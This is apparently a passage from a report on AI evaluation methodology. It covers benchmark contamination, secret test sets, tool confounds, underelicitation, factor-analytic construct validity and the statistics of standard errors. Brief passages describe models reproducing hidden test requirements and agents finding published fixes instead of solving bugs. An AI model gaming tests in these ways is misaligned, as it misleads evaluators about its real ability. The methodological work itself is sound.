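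DeepSWE's history suggests that new tasks may not stay new for long. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's developers wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public software projects, which limits contamination. In May 2026 the benchmark seemed to show that scores on other benchmarks were inflated. VentureBeat reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro but zero on DeepSWE. DeepSWE is also harder, so contamination may not explain the difference. About six months later, models did better on DeepSWE's now familiar tasks than on modified versions of them.

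Models sometimes output details of a hidden test that the task does not give them. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but does not specify vocal ranges. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* prompted Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. Music textbooks give vocal ranges, so this example could reflect general knowledge. A comparison with the model's predecessor, Kimi-K3, is stronger evidence. While solving 63 tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro mentioned apparent hidden rules on nine and Kimi-K3 did so on one, according to an automatic grader. An earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker also found that Kimi K3.1 kept following such rules after the researchers had changed the task to contradict them.

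An evaluator can hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to guess it. Wrong options are fairly arbitrary, so frequent exact guesses suggest that the model has seen the question before. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed the hidden option much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. They still sometimes guessed right on the new questions, perhaps because the options followed a pattern.

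But public tasks do not always inflate scores. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several cognitive abilities, has both public and private tasks. The paper estimated the ability of 47 model configurations separately from each set, and the two sets of estimates correlated at about 0.97. No model stood out as better on the public tasks alone. This is good evidence that contamination did not distort the ranking, but weaker evidence about the level of the scores. Statistical models of this kind usually estimate task difficulty from the same answers, so if every model had benefited equally from seeing the public tasks, those tasks would have looked easier.

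Results range from no visible effect to a drop of about 16 points, so no standard discount for contamination would be fair to all models. Evaluators need to measure the effect for each model and benchmark.

### Keeping the tasks secret

The safest way to prevent contamination is to keep the tasks from developers. In July 2026, NIST announced its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation program, which tests models in a sequestered environment on data their developers cannot see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that participation is voluntary and the first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. Researchers can contribute datasets and receive results for leading models in return.

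Secret tests are expensive because someone has to write new tasks and often pay experts to grade the answers. OpenAI calls this approach "resource-intensive" but increasingly necessary. The cost also keeps the tests small. NIST warned against using early results from its program to predict performance in all real-world applications, because the program starts with few datasets and tasks.

Keeping test questions secret also makes errors harder to find. Outside experts could audit Humanity's Last Exam because they could read its questions, but a private test with equally poor answer keys might go unchallenged. Giving independent auditors access to the questions can reduce this risk. Private questions also don't stay secret forever. Testing a model on its developer's servers sends the questions there, so evaluators need contractual or technical safeguards and a supply of replacement questions.

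### When tools replace the ability

Web access can turn a test of memory into a test of searching, as in the history example from Burnell and colleagues. As a minimum safeguard, they propose giving the people in the human baseline the same tools as the AI system. This makes the comparison fairer, but the test still measures how well each side searches rather than what it remembers.

Burnell and colleagues prefer to evaluate whole systems, including their built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how a system works and its parts may be impossible to separate. They acknowledge that, under this approach, a model seems more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

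Programming benchmarks based on public projects have the same difficulty. The coding-tool company Cursor warns that an agent with open access may find the known fix instead of solving the bug. Evaluations meant to measure how well agents use everything around a real project should keep that access, but an evaluator who wants to measure bug-fixing should block the routes to the published answer and read the transcripts for unexpected methods. Running the same tasks with and without a tool also shows how much the score depends on it.

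### When the test hides an ability

A low score can be just as misleading if the evaluator has not drawn out the system's best performance, a problem researchers call underelicitation. The prompt may be unclear, the format may hinder the system, or the system may have too little computing time.

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide examples of the last two in *CogBattery*. They gave 54 open-weight language models (which anyone can download and run) text versions of 13 psychological tests and compared the results with published human data. In one test, 2-back, the model reads a series of letters and must respond "MATCH" whenever the current letter is the same as the one two positions earlier (a target). Thirty-two models passed a minimal check by responding "MATCH" to targets more often than to other letters. Only three of them reached 80% accuracy, with targets and non-targets weighted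 equally, and these were the only three models in the study that reasoned before answering. One of the three has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than many of the models that did worse. Training also differed between the models, so a cleaner check would be to vary how much one model reasons and see whether its score rises with more reasoning.

Asking models to state their confidence also missed information in their outputs about which answers were right. Hou and colleagues asked models how confident they were in their answers to two-choice questions, and calculated how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one. Chance is 0.5, and people scored 0.714. For 41 models, stated confidence scored only 0.569 on average, but the probabilities that the same models assigned to the two answers scored 0.763. Whether this counts as poor metacognition depends on whether the definition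 includes the ability to report one's own uncertainty. If it does, the lower figure is the relevant one.

In another test, models judged whether strings of letters followed a hidden grammar and then bet one or two sweets on each answer. Thirty-seven of the 54 models always made the same bet, including Gemma3 27B, which judged 86.7% of the strings correctly but always bet one sweet. The researchers then repeated the test with 51 models, labeling the bets A and B and swapping the labels. Thirty of these models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, so for them the test mostly measured a preference for a letter.

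### Human tests and different errors

CogBattery also shows that a well-established human test can stop measuring the same ability when researchers adapt it for a language model. In a digit-span test, people repeat a list of digits from memory, forward or backward. In the text version, the list stays visible to the model. Models correctly repeated 75.0% of nine-digit lists forward, compared with 32.7% for people, but correctly reversed only 61.1% of three-digit lists, compared with 96.1% for people. Copying nine visible digits requires little memory, and a lack of memory is very unlikely to explain errors in reversing three visible digits. Hou and colleagues therefore do not treat either result as a measure of memory capacity.

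The same thing happens in a word-learning test with 16 words. On the first trial, models recalled 13.5 words on average and people recalled 7.2. Only the people improved with each repetition, but we can't infer much about how models learn from a test in which the words remain visible to them.

In other tests, models showed an effect known from people but made different errors. In the Stroop test, people see a color name printed in colored ink and must name the ink color. The text version replaces the ink with a written color label. When the word and the color conflicted, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5% for people and from 92.6% to 55.5% for models. On these trials, models answered with the distracting word 37.6% of the time and people 4.2%. A model can pass the trials without conflict by reading the word, so passing them doesn't show that it understood the instructions.

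In 2-back, some letters are lures, meaning that they appeared recently but not two positions earlier. Both people and models wrongly respond "MATCH" to lures more often than to ordinary non-matching letters. This similarity alone doesn't show that models keep track of letters much as people do. Most of the models could barely distinguish a real match from a lure. The gap between correct matches and false matches to lures was 36.7 percentage points for people and only 4.8 for models. Models also responded "MATCH" to 32.8% of the ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7.1% for people.

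Model size matters for some of these errors. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict in the Stroop test raised errors by only 4 points more than in people, with an interval from −3 to 14. The excess of false matches to ordinary letters in 2-back did not shrink in these models. It was 35 points, but with a wide interval, from about 10 to 64. The study did not include closed models such as GPT or Claude, so it is weak evidence about what the best systems can do.

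The human comparison also has limits. Nobody gave the text versions to people, so part of each gap may come from the change of format. The published test materials may have been in the training data, and the researchers did not check for this. The test labels also deserve some caution, because grouping the tests by categories such as working memory did not predict scores reliably better than grouping them at random.

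### Does it matter how a system succeeds?

One reply is that only performance matters. On this view, if a system gets the right answers, it makes no difference whether it reasons, remembers or does something that has no human equivalent. Burnell and colleagues take a similar view when they define their faculties by what a system accomplishes, not how. The psychologist Anne Anastasi, whom Cronbach and Meehl quote, dismissed mental processes distinct from performance as a "will-o'-the-wisp".

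The reply is right for some purposes. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer cares only whether the score on a block test predicts something useful, not whether a worker can manipulate blocks. A company whose staff will always use an AI system with web access does not need to know which answers came from memory.

It has to be clear which kind of performance matters. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that the maintainers of software projects would reject many AI-written solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers are different standards of performance. METR does not regard the rejections as evidence of a fundamental limit on the AI agents' abilities, since better prompting or human feedback might help.

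Saying that a system has a capability is also a claim about tasks it has not yet attempted, and for those tasks its method matters a great deal. If one system scores 100% on HumanEval by reciting published solutions and another does so by writing programs, only the second can be expected to solve a new problem. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about counselors, who need to know what a test measures because they must predict how people will behave in situations that no test has covered.

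A system can have the ability a test names without working like a human mind. A model that solves 2-back by writing out the letters and comparing them is not using working memory as people do. But if it still succeeds with longer sequences and unfamiliar symbols, it can track a sequence, whether or not its errors resemble people's. The resemblance would matter if someone claimed that the model had human-like working memory.

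The performance-based view is therefore defensible if the evaluator defines the ability by the range of tasks and conditions in which the system should succeed and tests the system across that range. For the history test, "recalls historical events without external tools" and "answers historical questions with web access" are both legitimate abilities, and an evaluator can measure each separately.

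## Can construct validity be given a number?

Most of the validity checks described so far end in a judgment, for example that a history test measures searching instead of memory. Psychologists also have statistical methods that express validity in numbers, based on how scores on different tests vary together across many test-takers. When applied to AI systems, these methods are good at showing when tests do not measure separate abilities. They are much less able to confirm that a test measures the ability it is named after, because differences in size and training raise or lower almost all of a system's scores together.

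### Tests that should agree and tests that should not

A correlation describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they have a perfect increasing linear relation, 0 if they have no linear relation, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Across systems, two tests of reasoning should correlate strongly with each other (convergent validity) and less strongly with tests of memory (discriminant validity). Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains why both are necessary. If two mathematics benchmarks correlate no more strongly with each other than with a geography quiz, they are evidence of a general ability to do well on benchmarks, but not of a specifically mathematical ability.

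These invented correlations pass both checks:

| | Reasoning 1 | Reasoning 2 | Memory 1 | Memory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning 1 | 1 | | | |
| Reasoning 2 | 0.75 | 1 | | |
| Memory 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1 | |
| Memory 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 |

The next table uses real data, and it fails. The data come from *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, in which Ilić and Gignac (2023) grouped 12 tests by ability and collected the scores of 591 models. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and WinoGrande asks which of two words completes a sentence.

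| | HellaSwag (reasoning) | Elementary mathematics (reasoning) | WinoGrande (reading) | European history (reading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1 | | | |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.45 | 1 | | |
| WinoGrande | 0.95 | 0.56 | 1 | |
| European history | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 1 |

The two reasoning tests correlate less strongly with each other than either does with the reading tests. The mathematics test has only 51 questions, so its scores contain more random error, but that error lowers all its correlations and cannot explain why those with the reading tests are higher. HellaSwag and WinoGrande may correlate so strongly because both require choosing the best completion of a short text.

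### What a loading means

To get a number for each test, psychologists assume that an unobserved ability, called a factor, lies behind the scores. In the one-factor model,

score = λ × ability + error.

The model is score = λ × ability + error, where λ is the test's loading. Score and ability are both standardized to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the systems studied. The error covers everything else that affects the score, including the test's format, and the model assumes that it is unrelated to ability. The correlation between score and ability is therefore λ, and the score's variance of 1 is the sum of λ² and Var(error). With a loading of 0.8, ability accounts for 64% of the variance in scores.

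An evaluator needs to reason in the other direction, from the score to the ability. The best linear prediction of the ability is λ × score, because the slope between two standardized variables equals their correlation. The part of the ability that this prediction misses has variance

Var(ability − λ × score) = 1 − 2λ² + λ² = 1 − λ².

If a test has a loading of 0.8 on an ability, its score leaves 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of the variance in that ability unexplained, so systems with the same score still differ in ability with a spread of 0.6 standard deviations. Suppose a system scores one standard deviation above average on a test so long that more tasks and runs would not change the result. Its expected ability is 0.8 standard deviations above average. If the variables are normally distributed, the 95% range runs from −0.4 to 2.0, so the system could be slightly below average or close to the top.

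| Loading | Share of score variance due to the ability | Spread left in the ability (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 0.14 |

Combining different tests of the same ability reduces this spread if their errors are unrelated, but adding more tasks of the same kind does not. Four different tests, each with a loading of 0.8, reduce it to 0.35.

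Researchers can estimate loadings without observing the ability, because two tests of one ability correlate at λ₁λ₂. With three tests,

λ₁ = √(r₁₂ r₁₃ / r₂₃),

where r₁₂ is the correlation between tests 1 and 2. If r₁₂ is 0.64 and the other two correlations are 0.56, the loadings are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. The calculation gives the same answer whatever the three tests have in common. A loading therefore measures construct validity only if the shared factor is the intended ability, and the correlations alone cannot establish that.

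### One factor behind almost everything

Factor analysis fits this model, or one with several abilities, to a whole table of correlations. Exploratory analysis groups the tests based on the data, while confirmatory analysis checks whether a grouping the researcher specified in advance fits the data.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was an early exploratory study of 29 models' results on 27 tasks. Ryan Burnell, who led it, was later the first author of the DeepMind framework. He and his colleagues found three factors that together explained 82% of the variance, and interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and language modeling (predicting the next word). But 29 models are very few for estimating 81 loadings, and the fit was poor. The comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.70, and researchers usually require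 at least 0.90. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters.

Ilić and Gignac first ran a confirmatory analysis with four abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular domains. The analysis failed, producing negative variances, which are impossible. A structure with one general factor behind all 12 tests and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading fitted the data acceptably, once they had also allowed three pairs of tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% for the general factor in people's intelligence test scores. It correlated at 0.54 with the AI models' number of parameters.

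Later studies found stronger general factors. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted sum of scores with the most variance. This sum, the first component, explained 90% of the variance across five benchmarks and 19 models.

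These benchmarks' names refer to different abilities (knowledge, mathematics, programming and science), so such loadings are evidence of poor discriminant validity. They would be excellent evidence of validity if all the benchmarks were supposed to measure the same ability.

### Is the general factor just size?

Size could produce a general factor on its own. Suppose two tests have nothing in common except that larger models do better on both, and each correlates at 0.8 with log size. They will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, exactly like two tests of one ability with loadings of 0.8. A partial correlation removes the effect of size:

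(r₁₂ − r₁ₛ r₂ₛ) / √((1 − r₁ₛ²)(1 − r₂ₛ²)),

where r₁ₛ and r₂ₛ are the tests' correlations with log size. In this example it is zero.

Several studies have made similar corrections. Krakauer removed the trend by release date, since newer models tend to do better on everything. Kearns and Hou and colleagues removed the effect of model size. *AGC-Bench* (2026), which tests creativity in six domains, removed differences in fluid reasoning to see whether its creativity factor was really general capability.

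| Source | What was removed | What was measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Release date | Variance explained by first component | 90% | 77% |
| Hou and colleagues | Log size | Variance explained by first component | 39% | 27% |
| Kearns | Log size | Average correlation between tests | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| *AGC-Bench* | Fluid reasoning | Variance explained by creativity factor | 81.5% | 76.8% |

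Shared variation remains in every case, but this doesn't show that the tests measure a separate ability, because an imperfect control leaves much of the common cause in place. Suppose two creativity tests measure only general capability, each with a loading of 0.9, and a reasoning test measures it with a loading of 0.8. The creativity tests correlate at 0.81, and still correlate at 0.61 after controlling for the reasoning test, even though creativity is not a separate ability in this example. The number of parameters is also an imperfect control, because models of equal size differ in how much and how well their developers trained them.

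Even if the general factor were due entirely to model size, the scores could still be meaningful. Older children are better than younger ones at both arithmetic and spelling, but an arithmetic test still measures arithmetic. Similarly, size may make a model better at reasoning, and if so, removing the effect of size also removes real differences in ability. But when all abilities improve together, the correlations cannot show which ability a given test measures.

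### Separating size from ability

Kearns tried to solve this with a structured capabilities model. Factor analyses had ignored size, while scaling laws, which predict performance from size, had ignored measurement error. In Kearns's model, size influences several abilities and these influence the scores, with room for error at both steps:

abilities = w × log(size) + residual

transformed scores = loadings × abilities + error.

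The transformation assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve as ability grows, from the level of guessing towards 100%. Kearns fitted the model to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 subtests of BIG-Bench Hard. The scores came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models that closed in March 2025. The next table compares the fitted model with two simpler versions. RMSEA measures misfit, so lower is better. The last column gives shares of the variance that the factors explain together.

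| Relation of score to ability | Size included | RMSEA | Two largest factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | No | 0.088 | 72% and 16% |
| S-shaped curve | No | 0.062 | 41% and 37% |
| S-shaped curve | Yes | 0.068 | 41% and 36% |

Kearns concludes that including size shows the dominant factor to be merely a proxy for size. The middle row contradicts this, because the S-shaped curve breaks up the dominant factor without any information about size. Size also still accounts for between 38% and 55% of the variance in each of the full model's three main factors. Including size did improve two measures that balance fit against complexity, but some improvement was likely because an AI model's size helps to predict its scores however its abilities are organized.

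Predicting unseen scores is a harder test than fitting known ones. Kearns left out one subtest at a time and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. He then used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the missing subtest to predict the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for a rival method based on principal components and 3.56 for model size alone.

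The structured model's lead over its rival is weak evidence. It won on 12 of the 19 subtests, and a fair coin would do at least that well 18% of the time. Kearns's significance test gave p = 0.64, and about 70% of the average lead comes from a single subtest. The comparison with size is much clearer, because both methods beat size alone on all 19 subtests. Scores on other tests therefore contain information about a model's abilities that its size does not. It is less certain what those abilities are, because Kearns described the main factors (simple counting and parsing, a feel for meaning, and keeping track of many steps) only after seeing which subtests grouped together.

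### Do human categories fit AI systems?

Hou and colleagues gave 54 models CogBattery, a set of 13 psychological tests in five groups: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition. These categories come from research on people, and the results allow a direct test of whether they also apply to models. If working memory is a distinct ability in these models, a model's scores on two working-memory tests should help predict its score on a third, beyond what its general level predicts.

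Hou and colleagues left out one family of related models at a time and predicted its models' scores on each test from the first principal component of the other 12 tests. Adding the average score on tests from the same psychological category reduced the prediction error by 3.0%, with an interval from −5.9% to 6.0%. Of all 600,600 ways to divide the tests into groups of the same sizes, 14.6% did at least as well as the psychological categories. Tests within a category correlated no more strongly than tests from different categories.

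The comparison with random groups could probably have detected categories as distinct as those in people. The researchers simulated 100 sets of scores with grouping of about that strength, and the true categories ranked in the top 5% in 97 of them. But the result applies to these text versions of the tests, and a digit-span test with the digits in view could hardly reveal a memory factor.

Good statistical fit is also weak evidence that a benchmark's name describes a real ability. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six structures for the six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The most flexible structure had the lowest misfit, with an RMSEA of 0.04, but on held-out data it had only a 77% chance of rating a right answer above a wrong one. A simpler structure, with a general factor and one unrelated factor per benchmark, had an RMSEA of 0.05 and a 95% chance.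 The flexible structures still fitted well when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random.

### Thousands of models, few independent ones

Factor analysis was designed for samples of separate people. Many models on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified or merged versions of a few originals, so they share most of their training and many of their errors. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591, mainly by removing those with similar names, which is a crude way to find models that share an original.

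Treating related models as independent makes the results look too certain, as it does with clusters of related tasks. If the 591 models were independent, a correlation of 0.73, about average in their data, would have a 95% interval from 0.69 to 0.77. If they carried only as much information as 23 independent models, the number of families in CogBattery, the interval would run from 0.45 to 0.88. Resampling whole families, as Hou and colleagues did, gives more realistic intervals, but the small number of families still limits their precision.

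Even unrelated developers train on overlapping internet text and aim at the same benchmarks, which Krakauer notes can make scores rise together without any shared mechanism. If developers change their methods, the correlations may change too. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks, but among four models from September 2024 onward it explained 64%. Four models are far too few to establish a change, but the drop is a reason for caution about applying old loadings to new systems.

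### Putting people and AI systems on one scale

Comparing AI systems with people requires a further condition, called measurement invariance. A test satisfies it if test-takers with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. In unstandardized units, the one-factor model is

score = intercept + loading × ability + error,

and full invariance requires the same intercept, loading and distribution of errors in both groups. A weaker form, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings. It is not enough for comparing levels of ability, as a simple example shows.

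Suppose people's expected score on a memory test is 50 + 10 × ability, where 0 is the average person's ability and 1 is one standard deviation above it. For AI systems, the expected score is 60 + 10 × ability, because the text version of the test keeps some of the material in view. The loadings are equal, meaning that ability raises the score by the same amount in both groups, but a system with the average person's ability would be expected to score 60, the same as a person with an ability of 1. An evaluator would therefore put the system at the 84th percentile of human memory instead of the 50th, and adding more tasks or people would not correct the mistake.

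Cognitive profiles like DeepMind's require invariance if they are used to claim that a system's memory is better than that of 84% of adults, and not just that the system outscores them on certain tasks.

Psychologists check for invariance when they move a test from one group of people to another. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that moving a test to language models also assumes invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) give an example from a personality questionnaire in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. An item asking whether the respondent is inventive and finds clever ways to do things had a loading on open-mindedness of 0.60 in a sample of 470 people but 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. The trait therefore explained 36% of the variance in people's answers and 6% in GPT-4's.

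The example shows how to check loadings, but it is weak evidence about differences between AI systems, because repeated runs of one model vary mostly through random sampling. CogBattery instead compares many models. Scores on its digit-span and Stroop tests correlated at 0.44 across models and 0.06 across people. This suggests that the tests have different loadings in the two groups, although the correlation could also be higher across models because they differ more in ability than the people do. A proper check would need many unrelated AI systems and many people taking identical tests.

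Failing the check would not stop researchers from studying AI systems with factor analysis. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses it to find patterns in models' scores, but treats the analogy with human testing as mathematical, not cognitive. Sühr and colleagues recommend new tests built around the ways AI systems actually differ.

### A coefficient or an argument?

Researchers disagree about whether any of these numbers can express validity. Kearns argues that convergent and discriminant validity are best justified quantitatively. The obvious candidate is λ², the share of score variance due to the construct. In 1955, Cronbach and Meehl considered this number and thought that factor analysis could sometimes estimate it, but that a single coefficient could not generally express construct validity.

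The main alternative treats validity as the strength of an argument for a particular use of a score. The American *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* define it as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use, so a score may be valid for one purpose and not for another. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality that were designed for people. The scores did not match how the models behaved in realistic tasks, and some correlations were negative. Even if the questionnaires had agreed closely with each other, they would not have been useful for predicting that behavior.

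Critics can object that this view makes validity too dependent on what people want from a test. Sühr and colleagues prefer a definition by the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues, under which a test of an attribute is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This definition makes validity a fact about the test, but correlations alone can't establish it. AI researchers are better able than psychologists to test for causation, because they can change a model's training or input and see whether the scores change as the theory predicts.

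For AI evaluation, the argument view has a strong point in its favor, because a loading depends on the group of systems as well as on the test. Take a test with a loading of 0.8 across systems of all sizes. Among leading systems, whose abilities might vary only half as much, the same test with the same error has a loading of

0.8 × 0.5 / √(0.8² × 0.5² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.55.

The same test is now a much poorer guide to which system is better. Hardy and colleagues found rankings similarly sensitive at the top. When they ranked models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard's average, about 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

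Numbers are still useful in an argument for validity, though unfavorable results are more decisive than favorable ones. If two tests of reasoning barely correlate across a varied group of systems, despite little random error, they cannot both be good measures of the same ability. High correlations are harder to interpret. Sühr and colleagues imagine a new intelligence benchmark whose makers support it by showing that it agrees with older ones. If the older benchmarks measure training effort instead, the agreement is evidence that the new one does too. A factor loading is more convincing when other explanations predicted a different result. An evaluator who reports one should name the systems and tests used to estimate it, because a loading estimated from thousands of related open-weight models is weak evidence of how well the same test separates the leading systems.

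## How are the uncertainties combined in one reported score?

An evaluator can combine the errors from tasks, runs and wordings into a single standard error by adding their variances, resampling the results or fitting a statistical model. These methods give similar answers if the study varied everything that matters and their assumptions hold. None of them can include an error that stayed the same throughout the study.

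In an invented example, a system averages 70% on 200 reasoning tasks, with a between-task variance of 0.12 and a run variance of 0.09. Its average score varies across equivalent wordings of the instructions with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, or a variance of 0.0004. The example assumes that each wording shifts the expected score on every task by the same amount. Letting the shift differ between tasks would make the standard errors somewhat larger.

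The evaluator could run each task once with a single wording, which takes 200 answers, or once with each of four wordings, which takes 800.

### Adding variance components

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, treats a test as a sample from all the tasks, graders and occasions that an evaluator could equally have used. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, describes its two stages. A G-study (generalizability study) estimates how much variance each source contributes. A D-study (decision study) uses those estimates to calculate how precise a planned evaluation would be.

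The calculation divides each variance by the number of independent draws over which the score averages. For n tasks, V wordings and K runs of each task with each wording,

SE² = (between-task variance)/n + (wording variance)/V + (run variance)/(nVK).

With a single wording, the variance is 0.0006 + 0.0004 + 0.00045 = 0.00145, so the standard error is 3.8 points. With four wordings, the variance is 0.0006 + 0.0001 + 0.0001125 = 0.0008125, so the standard error is 2.85 points. The usual formula has no term for wording and gives a standard error of only 3.2 points for the single-wording design.

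Messing extends the rule to graders and to interactions between sources. For G graders who each grade K times, the variance of the average score is

σ_t²/n + σ_w²/V + σ_g²/G + σ_tw²/(nV) + σ_tg²/(nG) + σ_wg²/(VG) + σ_c²/(nVG) + σ_r²/(nVGK).

The letters t, w and g stand for tasks, wordings and graders, and a pair of letters marks an interaction between two of them. The term σ_c² covers anything else specific to one combination of task, wording and grader, and σ_r² is the variation between repeated calls. The full version has two more terms for interactions with temperature. The formula assumes that the effects are independent and additive, that no important interaction involves more than two sources, and that the wordings are interchangeable. When Messing broke four of these assumptions in simulations, the bias was at most 9%.

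In Messing's tests on safety ratings and political ideology, naive standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the corrected ones were about two to three times as large. Collecting more data made the naive intervals less reliable. Messing took 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two AI answers is better, and had three language models grade them using five wordings each. Intervals based on one grader and one wording contained the average over all 15 combinations reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. Intervals from the full formula contained it at least 95% of the time. They were wider than needed to cover that average because they also allow for graders and wordings outside the 15 combinations.

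The same thing happens in the invented example if the evaluator uses one wording and leaves its variance out of the interval:

| Tasks | Naive standard error (points) | Actual standard error (points) | How often the "95%" interval contains the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 94% |
| 200 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 34% |

The naive interval keeps shrinking around the score that this particular wording produces.

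### Planning a study from a pilot

A pilot study can show where the variance comes from before the evaluator spends most of the budget. The pilot has to run some tasks more than once, because running each task only once shows just the total variance of 0.21.

Once the pilot has supplied the variances, the formula can compare designs:

| Design | Answers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, one wording, one run | 200 | 3.8 |
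| 200 tasks, each with one of four wordings in rotation | 200 | 3.4 |
| 200 tasks, one wording, four runs | 800 | 3.3 |
| 200 tasks, four wordings, one run of each | 800 | 2.85 |
| 800 tasks, one wording, one run | 800 | 2.6 |
| 800 tasks, each with one of four wordings in rotation | 800 | 1.9 |

Rotating the wordings requires no extra answers and reduces the error almost as much as running everything four times. Adding new tasks reduces it most, but they take more work to write than new wordings.

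Messing tried this kind of planning on 200 MMLU questions. In a pilot with 30 of them, the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the plan was to use the other 170 before adding wordings. Running each question three times with one wording gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the plan for the same number of calls. Running each question once with one wording worked well, but the error stopped falling when the questions ran out. The plan eventually reached half that error because it added wordings.

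In Kishore's simulated ratings of learners' English, rerunning the same grader was also a poor use of money. Five runs of one grading model with one wording raised reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while four ratings, from two models with two wordings each, raised it to 0.88.

Such plans can be unreliable because a pilot with few wordings or graders estimates their variance poorly. Kishore's estimate of the variance between four wordings was 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. In the invented example, if the 2-point standard deviation came from four wordings, the true value could plausibly be from 1.1 to 7.5 points. At 7.5 points, the four-wording design would have a standard error of 4.6 points instead of 2.85. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty by calculating reliability from many plausible sets of variances instead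 of a single best estimate, which produces an interval for the reliability.

### Resampling tasks, runs and people together

The bootstrap estimates an interval by resampling instead of using a formula. The evaluator draws a new dataset at random from the observed results, with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the recalculated scores.

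The difficult part is choosing what to draw. The 800 answers in the four-wording design are not independent, because each task appears four times and each wording 200 times. Drawing single answers at random ignores this dependence and gives a standard error of 1.6 points instead of the correct 2.85.

*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) offers a better procedure. It arranges the results in a grid, which in the example has tasks as rows and wordings as columns. It then draws a set of rows and, separately, a set of columns, and keeps every result where they cross. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) shows how to count repeats, using people and test items. If a draw includes one person twice and one item three times, each of that person's answers to the item enters the new dataset six times.

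Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can get the variance exactly right for crossed data of this kind. In *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, Owen and Eckles (2011) showed that drawing single ratings from about 100 million Netflix film ratings could understate the contribution of differences between films to the variance by a factor of 56,200. Drawing each factor separately is safer because it overstates the variance of a two-factor average, by a factor of at most about three and usually by much less. For the four-wording design, this method gives about 3.1 points on average.

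The same method works for a human baseline. Suppose 50 people each attempt the same 40 tasks. The variance in average ability between people is 0.02, the variance in difficulty between tasks is 0.05, and the remaining variance is 0.14. The correct standard error is 4.1 points. Drawing people and tasks separately gives about 4.3 points, while drawing single answers gives 1.0. When comparing these people with an AI system on the same tasks, the evaluator should use the same draw of tasks for both.

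Each run belongs to one task, so a draw that includes a task should include all of that task's runs. The average of those runs already reflects run variance, and drawing the runs again would count part of that variance twice. Drawing only the runs, with the tasks held fixed, gives an interval for benchmark accuracy.

Related tasks should also be drawn together. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which reanalyzes METR's data on software tasks, draws whole families of similar tasks. The newer of its two datasets has 228 tasks in only 79 families.

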